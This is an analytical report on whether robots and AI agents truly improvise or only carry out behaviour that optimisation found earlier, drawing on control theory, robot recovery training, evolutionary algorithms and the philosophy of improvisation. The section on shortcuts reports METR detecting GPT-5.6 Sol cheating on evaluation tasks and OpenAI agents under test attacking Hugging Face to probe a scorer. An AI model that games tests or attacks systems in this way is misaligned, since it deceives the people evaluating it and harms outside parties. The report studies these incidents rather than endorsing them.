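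Gaines describes an adaptive controller as having two levels. The lower level carries out a control policy, and the upper level selects that policy from a set. The choice of set is arbitrary, because one policy can often be redescribed as a class of simpler ones. Take a simple servo, a motor whose voltage depends on the distance still to go. If a policy is a formula linking voltage to distance, the servo has only one policy, but if a policy is a fixed voltage, the same servo with the same wiring selects a new policy at every moment and is adaptive. Gaines considered this useful to designers, because today's adaptive controllers would become "the 'control policies' of tomorrow", for some higher level to choose between.

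Gaines then gives a test that separates the servo from a person. If the sign of the input is reversed, an error to the left appears as an error to the right, so the servo drives the wrong way and begins to oscillate. A human operator tracking a target notices that the corrections are making things worse and reverses them in less than half a second. In his terms, the servo chooses its voltage by reading the situation but never checks whether its way of choosing works, whereas the operator does. The homeostat passes a slower version of the same test. How these systems respond to a reversed input therefore doesn't depend on the viewpoint, although what we call them does.

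A recent dispute about agency repeats much of this. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of four commitments, which concern the system's boundary, the source of its actions, the test for having a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as meaningful adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It instead proposes three ordered classes of information processing, with genuine agency only in the highest.

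The objection has force against anyone who thinks all frames are equally good, but less against Gaines. Speed is also relative to a frame, yet two people who agree on the frame can measure it, and one of them can be wrong. The proposed hierarchy itself includes sensors that link the environment to a system's internal states, so it relies on a boundary between inside and outside, the first of the four commitments. The dispute does show that saying learned policies are "really" adaptive and older controllers are not has no clear meaning until the speaker specifies the conditions and the standard.

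### An adaptive controller as a fixed function

The conceptual argument has a mathematical core that needs no definition of "adaptive". In the block example, substitution removed the changing gain θ and left a fixed function π of the history. The same works for any parameter that a fixed formula g updates from one step to the next:

θₜ = g(θₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Applying the formula to θₜ₋₁, then to θₜ₋₂ and so on, leads back to the starting value θ₀, which is fixed as well.

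A small example shows what this amounts to. A number x stands for the distance from a target, and the controller has to bring it to zero with actions u. Each action moves x according to

x(t+1) = x(t) + b · u(t)

where b is either +1 or −1, and the controller is not told which. This is Gaines's reversed wire. A servo that always applies u = −x reaches zero in one step if b is +1, but if b is −1 it doubles the distance every time. No other rule that looks only at the present x can be sure of doing better on its next move. From x = 4, an action u leads to 4 + u or to 4 − u, and since the average of these is 4, they cannot both be closer to zero than 4 is.

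A controller that remembers its last step can work out the sign. The last action moved x by b · u(t−1), so

b = (x(t) − x(t−1)) / u(t−1)

To make the next value zero it needs u(t) = −x(t)/b. Putting in the expression for b gives

u(t) = −x(t) · u(t−1) / (x(t) − x(t−1))

Let x start at 4 and let the first action be 1, simply to see what happens.

| | b = +1 | b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | x = 4 | x = 4 |
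| First action | 1 | 1 |
| After the first step | x = 5 | x = 3 |
| Second action, from the rule | −5 · 1 / (5 − 4) = −5 | −3 · 1 / (3 − 4) = 3 |
| After the second step | x = 5 − 5 = 0 | x = 3 − 3 = 0 |

An engineer could describe this controller as one that estimates an unknown parameter and then changes its policy to suit, or as a single line of arithmetic with three inputs, two of them from the previous step. Both descriptions are correct, and they fit the controller's behaviour equally well. The same line also works for values of b that the example did not mention, such as 0.5 or −3.

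The rule has a defect that recalls Feldbaum, because a controller at rest learns nothing. Once x has reached zero, the rule gives an action of zero, and the next step requires dividing zero by zero. The engineer has to add a clause that makes the controller use its last estimate of b after an action of zero. Suppose b then flips from +1 to −1 while x rests at zero, and a knock moves x to 2. The controller applies −2, which takes x to 4. From that mistake it computes an action of 4, which returns x to zero. Like the human operator, the controller makes one wrong move and reverses. The rule is still fixed, even with the extra clause.

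Gaines reports a crucial test of learning that Martens proposed in 1959: choose two tasks such that no controller could be adapted to both at once, and see whether a given controller can come to master either. If the task is to move closer to zero with the first action, the cases of positive and negative b make such a pair. A controller that carries its estimate over from earlier trials can master whichever case it is given repeatedly. The test detects a real property, memory, because it rules out a controller that has one good response for everything. But a fixed function of the history can also have memory.

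*A General Theory of Intelligence* disputes this description. It argues that an adaptive system's input-output relation cannot be specified as a computation, because the system may solve the same problem differently at different times. It adds that the designer still specifies computations, but at a higher level than the problems. The disagreement is mostly about what to count as the input. The relation changes with experience if the input is only the current problem, but stays fixed if the input is the system's whole history. The homeostat's random numbers don't change this, because they came from a table, which becomes part of the function. If a machine draws truly random numbers, the fixed function assigns a probability to each action.

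### Objections to the argument

If the derivation covers controllers, it seems to cover people too. What a person does next presumably depends on the body they were born with and everything that has happened to it since, so their behavior is also a fixed function of a long history, perhaps with some chance added. Critics can take this as a refutation, since an argument that puts a thermostat and a jazz musician in the same class appears to leave out the difference it was meant to explain.

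In 1950 Turing considered a related argument, that humans cannot be machines because no set of rules covers what a person should do in every circumstance. He replied that this confuses rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, with laws of behaviour, such as the law that a person will squeak if pinched. Someone may lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still be subject to laws of behaviour. Most defenders of the continuous view can therefore accept the consequence for people, but if they do, they must also accept that the derivation proves less than it seemed to. It shows that "this machine changes its own rule" cannot mark a difference in kind, because whether the statement is true of a machine depends on how the machine is described. The algebra does not rule out a difference elsewhere, for instance in how a system represents its situation.

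Critics also object that the function π exists only in theory. If x takes whole values from −100 to 100, a table for the servo needs 201 entries. If u takes the same values, a table for the rule with memory needs about eight million. For a camera image of 100 by 100 dots, each black or white, the number of possible images has more than 3,000 digits, so nobody could write down a response to each, let alone to each sequence of images. If this objection is right, calling a learned policy "just" a fixed function is as uninformative as calling a novel just one of the possible strings of letters.

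This argument is right about tables but does not separate learned policies from written ones. The one-line feedback controller would also need an enormous table if it read its camera pixel by pixel, yet an engineer can write it. The relevant measure is the length of the shortest program, not the size of the table. Even a short program can produce complex behaviour. Turing described a program of his on the Manchester computer that used a thousand units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its answers to new numbers from the old ones. A trained network also exists in written form. The part of π0.7 that generates its movements would fill about 1.7 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and it is not known how much shorter a file could be and still produce the same useful behaviour.

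In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up its replies in a table covering every stage of every sensible conversation of a certain length. It would converse as well as a person, yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because its makers had done all the thinking. If he is right, two systems can compute the same function and still differ in kind because they compute it differently. This counts against inferring that two systems are the same kind of thing merely because both are fixed functions. It also counts against the method of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who deliberately ignored inner structure. But it does not obviously help those who think learned behaviour is new, since a network that had memorised its training examples would resemble Block's machine more closely than the homeostat does.

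Even someone who grants the whole argument can deny that it settles much, because a difference in degree can matter as much as a difference in kind. Turing suggested how, with an analogy from nuclear physics. A neutron that enters a small pile of uranium sets off a disturbance that dies away, but above a critical size the disturbance grows. He wondered whether minds, and machines, might have a similar threshold, beyond which one idea leads to a whole theory. In the simplest version, each event causes k further events on average, and a single event leads to a total of

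1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. With k at 0.5 the total is 2, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. From 1 upwards the sum has no limit.

The same arithmetic applies to a robot that repairs its own mishaps but sometimes knocks something over in the process. If each repair causes 0.9 new mishaps on average, one slipped part leads to an average of ten repairs before the table is back in order. At 1.1, the disorder tends to grow until somebody steps in. An engineer might get from 1.1 to 0.9 through small improvements to the gripper and the camera, without changing the design. The continuous view allows for such a threshold, and we would need measurements to tell whether learned policies have crossed one.

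## The case that "improvisation" overreads optimisation

Sceptics about improvisation doubt that a robot regrasping a slipped washer is itself dealing with the problem. The two views so far both accept that it is, though they disagree about how new this is. The sceptics think training found the response beforehand or copied it from people, and the robot only carries it out when the washer slips. In their view, calling this improvisation would credit the robot with work that people and computers had finished months earlier.

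### Where recoveries come from

Imitation learning fits a network to recordings of people, and it teaches little about recovery if the recordings show only clean successes. Suppose that a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and that one mistake puts the robot in a situation unlike any recording, from which it never gets back. Over a task of T steps, the expected number of wasted steps is about

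ε · T² / 2

because there are T chances to make the mistake, and it wastes half the task on average. With ε at 0.1%, a task of 200 steps loses about 20 of them, and a task twice as long loses nearly four times as many. If the robot can get back to a familiar situation within five steps, the loss over 200 steps falls to about one.

Engineers therefore put recoveries into the data on purpose. An early method, DAgger, lets the policy run, asks an expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and retrains it with the answers. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, had a person watch the robot and take over when failure seemed close. The person first moved the arms back to a situation that the policy knew, then completed the current part of the task, and the network trained on both movements. Moving back is the easier one to learn. A shirt can lie on a table in many ways before the robot puts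 it on a hanger, but it can hang properly in only a few. Once the robot can go back and retry, and if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of success within n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 50% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts is about 94%. Hu and colleagues report better results than the best earlier method on tasks such as hanging shirts and packing takeaway boxes, using a tenth of the data-collection time.

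When such a robot backs away from a crooked hanger and tries again, it is reproducing a sequence that its network learned from people who performed it many times with handheld controllers. A viewer may think instead that the robot has noticed a mistake and worked out what to do. Other teams are looking for less laborious ways to teach recovery. *EgoRecovery* (2026) uses recordings of people recovering from staged failures with their own hands, which yield over ten times as much usable recovery data per hour as remote control of a robot. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) describes FLARE, a method that disturbs demonstrations to teach retries and adds a monitor that chooses between continuing and resetting.

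Recoveries also get into the data by accident. Hu and colleagues found them in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a dataset of robot demonstrations. But at that rate, 50,000 episodes would still include 1,840 with recoveries. Generalist says it did not explicitly train GEN-1's recoveries, yet half a million hours of people handling objects very probably include a lot of fumbling.

Reinforcement learning can produce a recovery that nobody demonstrated. A simple version raises the probability of each chosen action in proportion to R − b, where R is the attempt's score and b is the average score, and lowers it when R − b is negative. Suppose that after a missed grasp the robot usually moves on with an empty gripper, but randomly reaches again one time in ten. Reaching again succeeds half the time, which scores 1, and every other outcome scores 0. The average b is then 0.05, so R − b averages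 +0.45 for reaching again and −0.05 for moving on. Over many attempts, reaching again becomes the robot's usual response. By the time engineers freeze the weights, the retry is as firmly part of the policy as the grasp, so its absence from the demonstrations doesn't prove that the robot improvised it.

If recoveries depend on what training happened to cover, a policy's success in ordinary runs should be a poor guide to how well it recovers. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two simulated environments, RoboTwin and LIBERO. It used 2,000 moments at which a run had gone wrong, for instance because the robot had lost its grip or approached the wrong object, but the task was still possible. Each test replayed the recorded actions up to that moment and then handed control to a policy. On LIBERO, all six policies completed at least 85% of tasks from the normal start. UnifoLM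 had the highest rate, 98.83%, but this fell to 48.00% when it had to recover. π0.5 recovered best, at 64.40%, although it had done slightly worse than UnifoLM from the normal start.

The size of the drop partly reflects the choice of moments, because Li and colleagues kept only those from which a set of reference policies had recovered in 10% to 90% of trials. The comparison between policies is more informative. On RoboTwin, policies recovered from 15% to 20% of the moments taken from their own failed runs, while other policies recovered from 58% to 70% of the same moments. Some of that gap also comes from the selection, since each policy had already failed there once. Still, the pattern fits the sceptics' account, in which each policy can recover from some kinds of failure but not others. It doesn't prove that the recoveries are copies, because what people can improvise also depends on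 what they have practised.

### Inventions that took generations

Optimisation has surprised researchers for decades, even in systems that nobody would describe as thinking. An evolutionary algorithm copies designs or programs, changes the copies at random, and keeps those that score best on a measure called the fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from people who had run such algorithms. In 1994 Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of walking, and scored them by their average speed over the ground during a ten-second life. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. When a 20-metre tower falls, its middle moves ten metres sideways, so it averages one metre per second without taking a step. To prevent this, Sims had to let the creatures topple before he started measuring.

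Other results were legitimate but still unexpected. One team evolved gaits for a six-legged robot, looking for the fastest one for each combination of how long each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait could exist if no foot touched the ground at all. Evolution found one, in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In another experiment, small robots with two wheels and two light sensors had to reach a lamp. The researchers wondered whether evolution would produce a well-known design that connects each sensor to the opposite wheel so that the robot steers towards the light. Many of the evolved robots spun their way to the lamp instead. A large share of the possible settings produces spinning, while the standard design needs a delicate balance, so a random search is far more likely to find spinning.

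Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and stress that it is the experimenter who experiences it. They still call evolution creative, because it produces original and effective things, though without foresight. A sceptic about improvisation can agree, since the creativity lies in the search over many generations. Sims's towers, for example, were already tall when their ten-second run began, and they do nothing inventive during it.

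The same holds, less obviously, for agents that respond to one another. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. The only other scoring rule was a penalty for leaving the play area, so no agent was rewarded directly for using a box. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. The teams went through six stages of strategy, each a response to the one before.

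| Strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | About 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto boxes from the locked ramps and ride them to the shelter | About 380 million |
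| Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps, but the seekers began riding boxes instead. They could do this only because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they were not standing on the ground. The seekers developed the response over 380 million games, which would last more than 700 years at one minute per game, as random variations that helped them repeatedly raised their score. A seeker that finds the ramps locked and takes a box seems, to someone watching a single game, to have had an idea, but the response was already in its weights when the game began.

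If the agents had become generally resourceful, their experience should have helped them a lot with other tasks. Baker and colleagues tested them on tasks including navigation and construction. On some, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster or performed better in the end than agents without that experience, but the differences were "not drastic". Less varied game layouts also led to fewer stages, so the inventions depended on what the designers put into the training.

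### Shortcuts to a high score

Falling instead of walking is a case of specification gaming, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. Lehman and colleagues give several examples from GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores each candidate by the tests it passes. One test checked whether a program's output was sorted. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. The search kept whatever scored well, and an empty list was easier to reach than a correct repair. Such results can look cunning even though nothing in the search represented what the test was for.

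Software agents based on language models now produce shortcuts of this kind on a larger scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take on tasks that the model can complete half the time. To estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Leaving out the runs with cheating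 gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

So the results of the same runs differ more than twentyfold, depending on whether a shortcut counts as a solution. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement, and believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. For the sceptic, these runs resemble GenProg's empty list. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score, so a model trained this way may tend to look for loopholes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI agents under test attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and that METR and Redwood Research concluded the agents' main motive was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

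### What observers read into behaviour

Sceptics also argue that people see improvisation where there is none because a fixed routine can look thoughtful. Their favourite example is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes back for the cricket. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she returns it to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported this in 1879, moved the cricket forty times on one wasp with the same result. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

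In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its sources and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. Fabre saw wasps in another colony of the same species drag the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp on three days, and she gave up the inspection after four, four and seven displacements. The most systematic study, by Jane Brockmann (1985), covered 31 wasps, with up to 15 displacements each. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time, ten stopped repeating it, and the others stopped searching or didn't finish for other reasons. In some species the visit also has a use, because the wasp turns round in the burrow.

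Keijzer suggests that the Sphex story survives because people automatically sort things into agents and mechanisms, partly according to whether they can control them. In a 2003 experiment, displays that usually looked alive to viewers stopped looking alive when the viewers could start them at will. The wasp seems to become a machine once the experimenter can make her repeat herself. If Keijzer is right, a robot's audience and its engineers may get opposite impressions of the same retry, because only the engineers can reset the scene and trigger it again. Neither impression is evidence about how the robot works. People repeated the Sphex story for decades as a warning against reading too much into behaviour, but they underestimated the wasp.

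The standard safeguard against overinterpreting behaviour is Morgan's canon, which the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan put forward in 1894. He advised against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Applied to robots, this means not speaking of improvisation if a trained retry accounts for what we see. The canon puts the burden of proof on whoever claims improvisation, but it is not evidence that the robot is only retrying. The lower explanation also has to fit the behaviour, and if a robot recovers from thousands of different mishaps, a general rule may be a simpler assumption than thousands of memorised responses. Morgan later added that the canon does not exclude higher processes if there is independent evidence for them.

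Demonstration videos make the problem worse when their makers give no failure rates. Suppose that a robot recovers from only one mishap in ten. If a company films fifty mishaps, the chance that it captures at least one recovery is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

A clip of that recovery looks the same as one from a robot that recovers nine times out of ten. Long unedited recordings are better evidence because their makers can leave less out, but someone still has to count the mishaps in them.

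### Optimised and improvised

Defenders of the word "improvisation" can accept most of this argument and still reject its conclusion. A behaviour can be both optimised and improvised, because "optimised" describes how a system acquired the behaviour and "improvised" describes what the system does in a situation. Jazz musicians improvise even though natural selection shaped their brains and years of practice shaped their playing, so an origin in optimisation does not rule out improvisation.

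This reply removes a supposed contradiction, but it does not show that any particular machine improvises. The working definition of improvisation requires the system to put its response together on the spot, so it matters when the search for that response happened. During training, a procedure tries many variants and keeps the ones that score well. While acting, a system may also generate and compare responses to its current situation. Samuel's checkers program did both. Its method of scoring positions came from training, but it found each move by looking ahead during the game.

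The reply fails for Sims's towers and for the program that returns an empty list, because all the searching was over before they ran. It is slightly stronger for the hide-and-seek agents. Seekers learned to ride boxes during training, but rooms and walls differ from game to game, so a seeker has to fit its route to the layout. A feedback controller makes the same sort of adjustment, with less skill, when a block is moved.

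The six-legged robot is a better case. Its designers wanted it to cope with damage, and evolution in simulation supplied only a large collection of gaits, including the elbow walk. When a leg broke, the robot tried out gaits in the real world and within two minutes settled on one that still worked. Optimisation produced the collection, but the robot found the gait for its injury by searching after the injury happened. However, it could not search far beyond the kinds of gait the simulation had provided.

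Keijzer's history contains an even clearer example, which the entomologist Walter Teschner described in 1959. On a steep slope, his wasp number 91 failed six times to seize her caterpillar before it slid away. The seventh time, she gripped it in the middle instead of at the front, dragged it above the opening, and held it back with her legs while she turned round. Although evolution had optimised the wasp, she seems to have found a new method after her usual one failed. This is a single observation, and nobody knows whether other wasps on slopes do the same.

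The reply may be strongest for software agents. An agent with frozen weights can write a plan, run a command, read the result and revise the plan. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment. Training may have instilled the tendency to look for loopholes, but a loophole specific to one test has to be found during that test, unless something very similar occurred in training. Some of the cheating was therefore probably improvised. METR wanted to measure capability, and did not separate new shortcuts from familiar ones.

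When a robot retries a task, the pattern of its attempts can help to distinguish a trained habit from a search. Suppose an object can be gripped in four ways, only one of which works. A robot that picks a grip at random each time will succeed within four attempts 68% of the time. One that never repeats a failed grip will always succeed within four, but it needs some record of its earlier attempts. Training may well have taught it to rule out failures, but the grip it ends up using depends on what it learns from the object.

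## What improvising requires and how to test for it

Whether a robot that rules out failed grips is improvising depends on how improvising is defined. So far, this report has used the word to mean making up a suitable response on the spot to a situation nobody planned for. Musicians, philosophers and engineers who use the word carefully each keep some parts of this definition and drop others.

### Practice and spontaneity

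Accomplished jazz improvisers have practised for years and often for decades. Philosophy of Jazz's *What is improvisation* therefore rejects the definition, often found in dictionaries, of improvising as performing without preparation. In *On Musical Improvisation*, Alperson (1984) describes how improvisers learn by copying phrases and even whole solos from other players, building up a personal repertoire, and finding out which scales suit which chords. He writes that even the freest improviser does not create from nothing.

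An improviser may therefore reuse material, within limits. Mark Gridley and two co-authors, quoted in Philosophy of Jazz, allow familiar patterns if the player reorganises them while playing. The philosophers Young and Matheson require only that earlier decisions do not completely determine the structure of the performance. By these standards, a robot can improvise with movements it learned in training.

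A saxophonist who memorizes Coleman Hawkins's 1939 improvisation on "Body and Soul" and plays it note for note is not improvising, although a listener may hear the same notes. For Alperson, an improvisation is an action as well as a structure of sounds, and a recording is only a record of that action. Similarly, a video of a robot shows its movements but not whether the robot put them together as it moved.

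The musical definitions do not require an unexpected situation. Jazz players usually know the tune and its chords in advance, and they improvise because they want to. Alperson, however, quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell on a sense closer to the one used in robotics, in which people need to improvise when they are unprepared or when the most convenient resources fail.

Gilbert Ryle argued in "Improvisation" (*Mind*, 1976) that ordinary thinking involves improvisation. A person who thinks about what they are doing applies a skill they already have to a partly new situation, so their response has to be partly new too. Mere habit does not do this. According to Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, Ryle took skill and habit to differ in category, not in degree. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, objects that Ryle ran together two senses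 of "automatically". People use the word to explain how someone succeeds without paying attention, as when a pianist plays a scale while talking, but also to explain why an action goes wrong, as when someone drives to their old office on the way to a new job. If Hertzberg is right, showing that a robot's response is automatic does not show that it is a mindless habit.

Ryle's idea can also become too broad to be useful. The blog post *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012) reads him as saying that action always involves improvisation, and Alperson accepts that in one sense it does. But if every action is improvised, we can't use the word to distinguish one robot from another. We have to ask how much of a response is new, and in what respect.

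### Three definitions from engineering

Robots on building sites often face situations that nobody planned for. Atibila, Kamat and Menassa (2026), in *Advancing Improvisation in Human-Robot Construction Collaboration*, reviewed 214 articles on construction robotics and distinguished improvisation from learning. In their scheme, a robot uses learning to handle variations within a known family of tasks, and improvises when neither demonstrations nor experience give direct guidance. At their low level of improvisation, a robot cannot respond to unexpected conditions. At the moderate level, it adapts within what it has learned and seeks guidance. At the high level, it generates creative solutions by itself and combines knowledge from several sources.

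A bricklaying robot ranks near the bottom if it can shift each brick by a few millimetres after a laser reading but cannot change the laying pattern when the mortar is poor. Robots that learn from demonstrations rank only slightly higher, because they are limited to "interpolating between learned examples". If people have shown such a robot how to install panels one metre and two metres wide, it may manage one that is 1.5 metres wide.

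The upper end of the scale is less consistent. At the fifth of Atibila and colleagues' six levels of collaboration, robots search shared online databases for similar cases and, for the first time, improvise better than an average experienced worker. Yet people still handle situations with no precedent in the databases, which are the ones that call for improvisation under the scheme's own distinction. A robot's rating at this level seems to reflect its access to other people's solutions.

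Computer scientists who wanted programs to vary jazz melodies arrived at a mathematical definition. Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Control Improvisation*, let I be the set of all sequences that obey a hard constraint, such as the harmonic rules of a style. A is the part of I that also meets a soft constraint, such as similarity to a reference melody. An improviser is a program that draws a sequence w at random so that

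P(w is in I) = 1

P(w is in A) ≥ 1 − ε

P(w) ≤ ρ for every w in I

The program must always obey the rules and usually stay close to the reference, and no single result may come up too often. (The full definition also allows a minimum probability for each sequence, which is useful in software testing but not needed in music.)

In the worked example, the reference is the string 001, and the hard constraint forbids two 1s in a row. This leaves five three-digit strings: 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101. The soft constraint allows a difference of at most one digit from the reference, which only 000, 001 and 101 satisfy. If ε is 0 and ρ limits each string's probability to 1/4, no improviser exists, because the probabilities of those three strings add up to at most 3/4. If ε rises to 1/4, the program can choose evenly among those three and 100, which violates the soft constraint.

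This definition captures variety and fit, but the designers of the programs it covers provide for everything in advance. In *Reactive Control Improvisation* (2018), the program also has to respond to an opponent, and the three constraints must hold whatever the opponent does. The designer still lists the opponent's possible moves beforehand. Improvising also doesn't require randomness. Someone who fixes a leaking pipe with a bicycle tube may have improvised even if they would do the same thing in the same situation again.

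An unforeseen difficulty is central to the definition in Sarathy and Scheutz (2017), *The MacGyver Test*, named after a television agent who gets out of danger with paper clips and rubber bands. Let K be the set of situations that an agent can bring about with the actions it knows, and W the set that it could bring about with everything its body and surroundings allow. A MacGyver problem has a goal g such that

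g is in W but not in K

Suppose a robot has to tighten a screw and the screwdriver is missing. Its rules allow only the tool designed for each fastener, so no plan can succeed. The robot has to relax that rule, consider other objects, and discover that a coin fits the slot. If the screw sits in a deep hole, the robot may have to hold the coin with pliers. Once it has found the new action, it can work out the remaining steps by ordinary planning.

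A second paper, *MacGyver Problems* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2018), connects this with psychological theories of insight. Some theories treat insight as a search through different ways of representing a problem, and others as the retrieval of a similar case from memory. If the retrieval theories are right, people also recall something when they improvise, and a definition that ruled out all recall would rule out human improvisation too.

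### Four conditions

These definitions suggest four conditions for improvising: nobody planned for the situation, the agent put the response together at the time, the response serves the goal, and the agent did not retrieve it whole from training.

| Definition | Situation not provided for | Put together at the time | Serves the goal | Not retrieved whole | Understanding or intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
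| Ryle | In part | In part | Yes | Yes | Attention to the task |
| Music, as in Alperson | No | Yes | As a standard of quality | Yes | Intention |
| Atibila and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear where robots consult databases | Reasoning, at the high level |
| Fremont and colleagues | No | By random choice | Yes | Only by limiting repetition | No |
| Sarathy and Scheutz | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, since known actions are not enough | No |

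A response devised "at the time" can take days. Sarathy and Scheutz give the example of Apollo 13, whose crew had to lower the carbon dioxide in their spacecraft. People worked for two days on a way to connect canisters from one part of the craft to the life support of another. The crew then built the device from materials on board, including a sock, a plastic bag and the cover of a flight manual. This was slower than musical improvisation, but the team still devised the solution after the problem arose. Whoever carries out an improvised plan also need not have improvised it. Atibila and colleagues cite research on building crews in which forepersons often improvise new plans and the crew executes them. Sceptics can say that a robot with frozen weights resembles the crew, with training in the role of the foreperson.

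A machine may respond to an unforeseen situation with a scripted routine. For example, "put the part down and start again" may work after a mishap that no engineer imagined, even though an engineer wrote the whole routine. Conversely, an agent may work out a response itself that happens to match something in its training data, so a close match is evidence of recall but does not prove it.

Only Ryle and the musical accounts clearly require a state of mind. According to Alperson, listeners hear an improvisation as the expression of human design or intention, and they make allowances for wrong notes to follow what the player is trying to do. Sarathy and Scheutz have a judge assess the behaviour, whatever internal mechanism produces it. Their approach suits robots better, because people can agree on whether a robot has put the block in the bowl even if they disagree about whether its network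 has intentions.

Without intention, however, the definition needs another way to exclude accidents, such as a robot's elbow knocking the block into the bowl. With a person, we would ask what they meant to do. With a robot, we can change the starting position and see whether it still succeeds by a suitably different movement. A single success could be luck, so the test needs repeated attempts, and twenty from different positions are often enough to tell skill from luck.

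### A script and the homeostat

The branching script in the block example serves the goal in its listed cases, but the engineer anticipated those cases and wrote the responses. A longer script may have so many branches that it runs through a combination nobody considered as a whole. It then assembles familiar parts in a new order, as a jazz player does, but this is at most a weak form of putting a response together, because each branch still responds to a condition the engineer foresaw.

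Ashby's homeostat does much better. Ashby had not given it a response to a reversed connection or to joined magnets, but after the change it found one among the settings he had supplied. That response served its goal of stability. The homeostat had no training from which to retrieve a response, so it meets all four conditions if they are read literally.

The homeostat searched blindly, without the acquired skill that Ryle and the musicians take for granted, yet one could conclude that it improvised in a very small way. The four conditions therefore admit both a resourceful agent and one that just keeps trying things at random. To tell them apart, we have to measure how much better an agent does than random trying would.

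### The banana and the dustpan

Generalist fine-tuned GEN-1.5 on five minutes of demonstrations in which people brushed a block into a bowl. Generalist then offered the robot other tools, without giving it any instructions in language. The robot used a banana as a brush, and it found various ways to lift the block with a dustpan and dump it into the bowl. In another case, Generalist fine-tuned the model with a single weight update to put a block into a bowl, then covered the bowl with paper. The robot was able to remove the paper before putting the block in, and sometimes put the paper back afterwards.

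The task-specific demonstrations covered neither situation, but the banana is weak evidence that the robot improvised. A policy that repeated the brushing movement regardless of what the gripper held might also have swept the block into the bowl, because a banana is long and fairly stiff. The dustpan is better evidence, since a brushing movement pushes a block and does not lift it. The robot's movements also varied, so the model probably did not replay a single recording, though it may have drawn on several.

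Removing the sheet of paper served the goal, but nothing in the task called for putting it back. People who open a container to put something in often close it again, so the pretraining recordings probably contain that sequence many times. The model may have followed this familiar routine with the paper in place of a lid. A jazz musician might still call this improvisation, because the familiar parts appear in a new setting.

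Whether the model retrieved the whole dustpan response from its training data depends on how narrowly we describe that response. Generalist states that its fine-tuning data contains no dustpan "used this way" and that, to the best of its knowledge, neither does its pretraining data. This is plausible if the phrase means lifting a block into a bowl. But if it means scooping something up and tipping it into a container, recordings made in homes very likely include it, because that is what dustpans are for.

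Generalist also found that improvisation became stronger with fewer fine-tuning steps, and suggested that lightly adapted models can draw on a broader repertoire from pretraining. It compared such brief training to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". Both remarks fit either reading, because a repertoire can supply finished responses or the parts of new ones.

### What a search by description can miss

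To look for precedents, Generalist ran a nearest-neighbour language search over 1,891,392 scenes. It showed what it called approximately the closest activities and found little resemblance to the dustpan case. It does not describe the method in detail, but such searches usually compare written descriptions. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, or vector, so that descriptions with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If q is the vector of the query and d that of a scene, a common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

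similarity = (q · d) / (|q| · |d|)

The search returns the scenes for which this number is highest. It can find "scooping crumbs with a dustpan" even if the query is "lifting a block with a dustpan", because the meanings are close. A search of nearly two million scenes is better evidence than the memory of the people who collected them.

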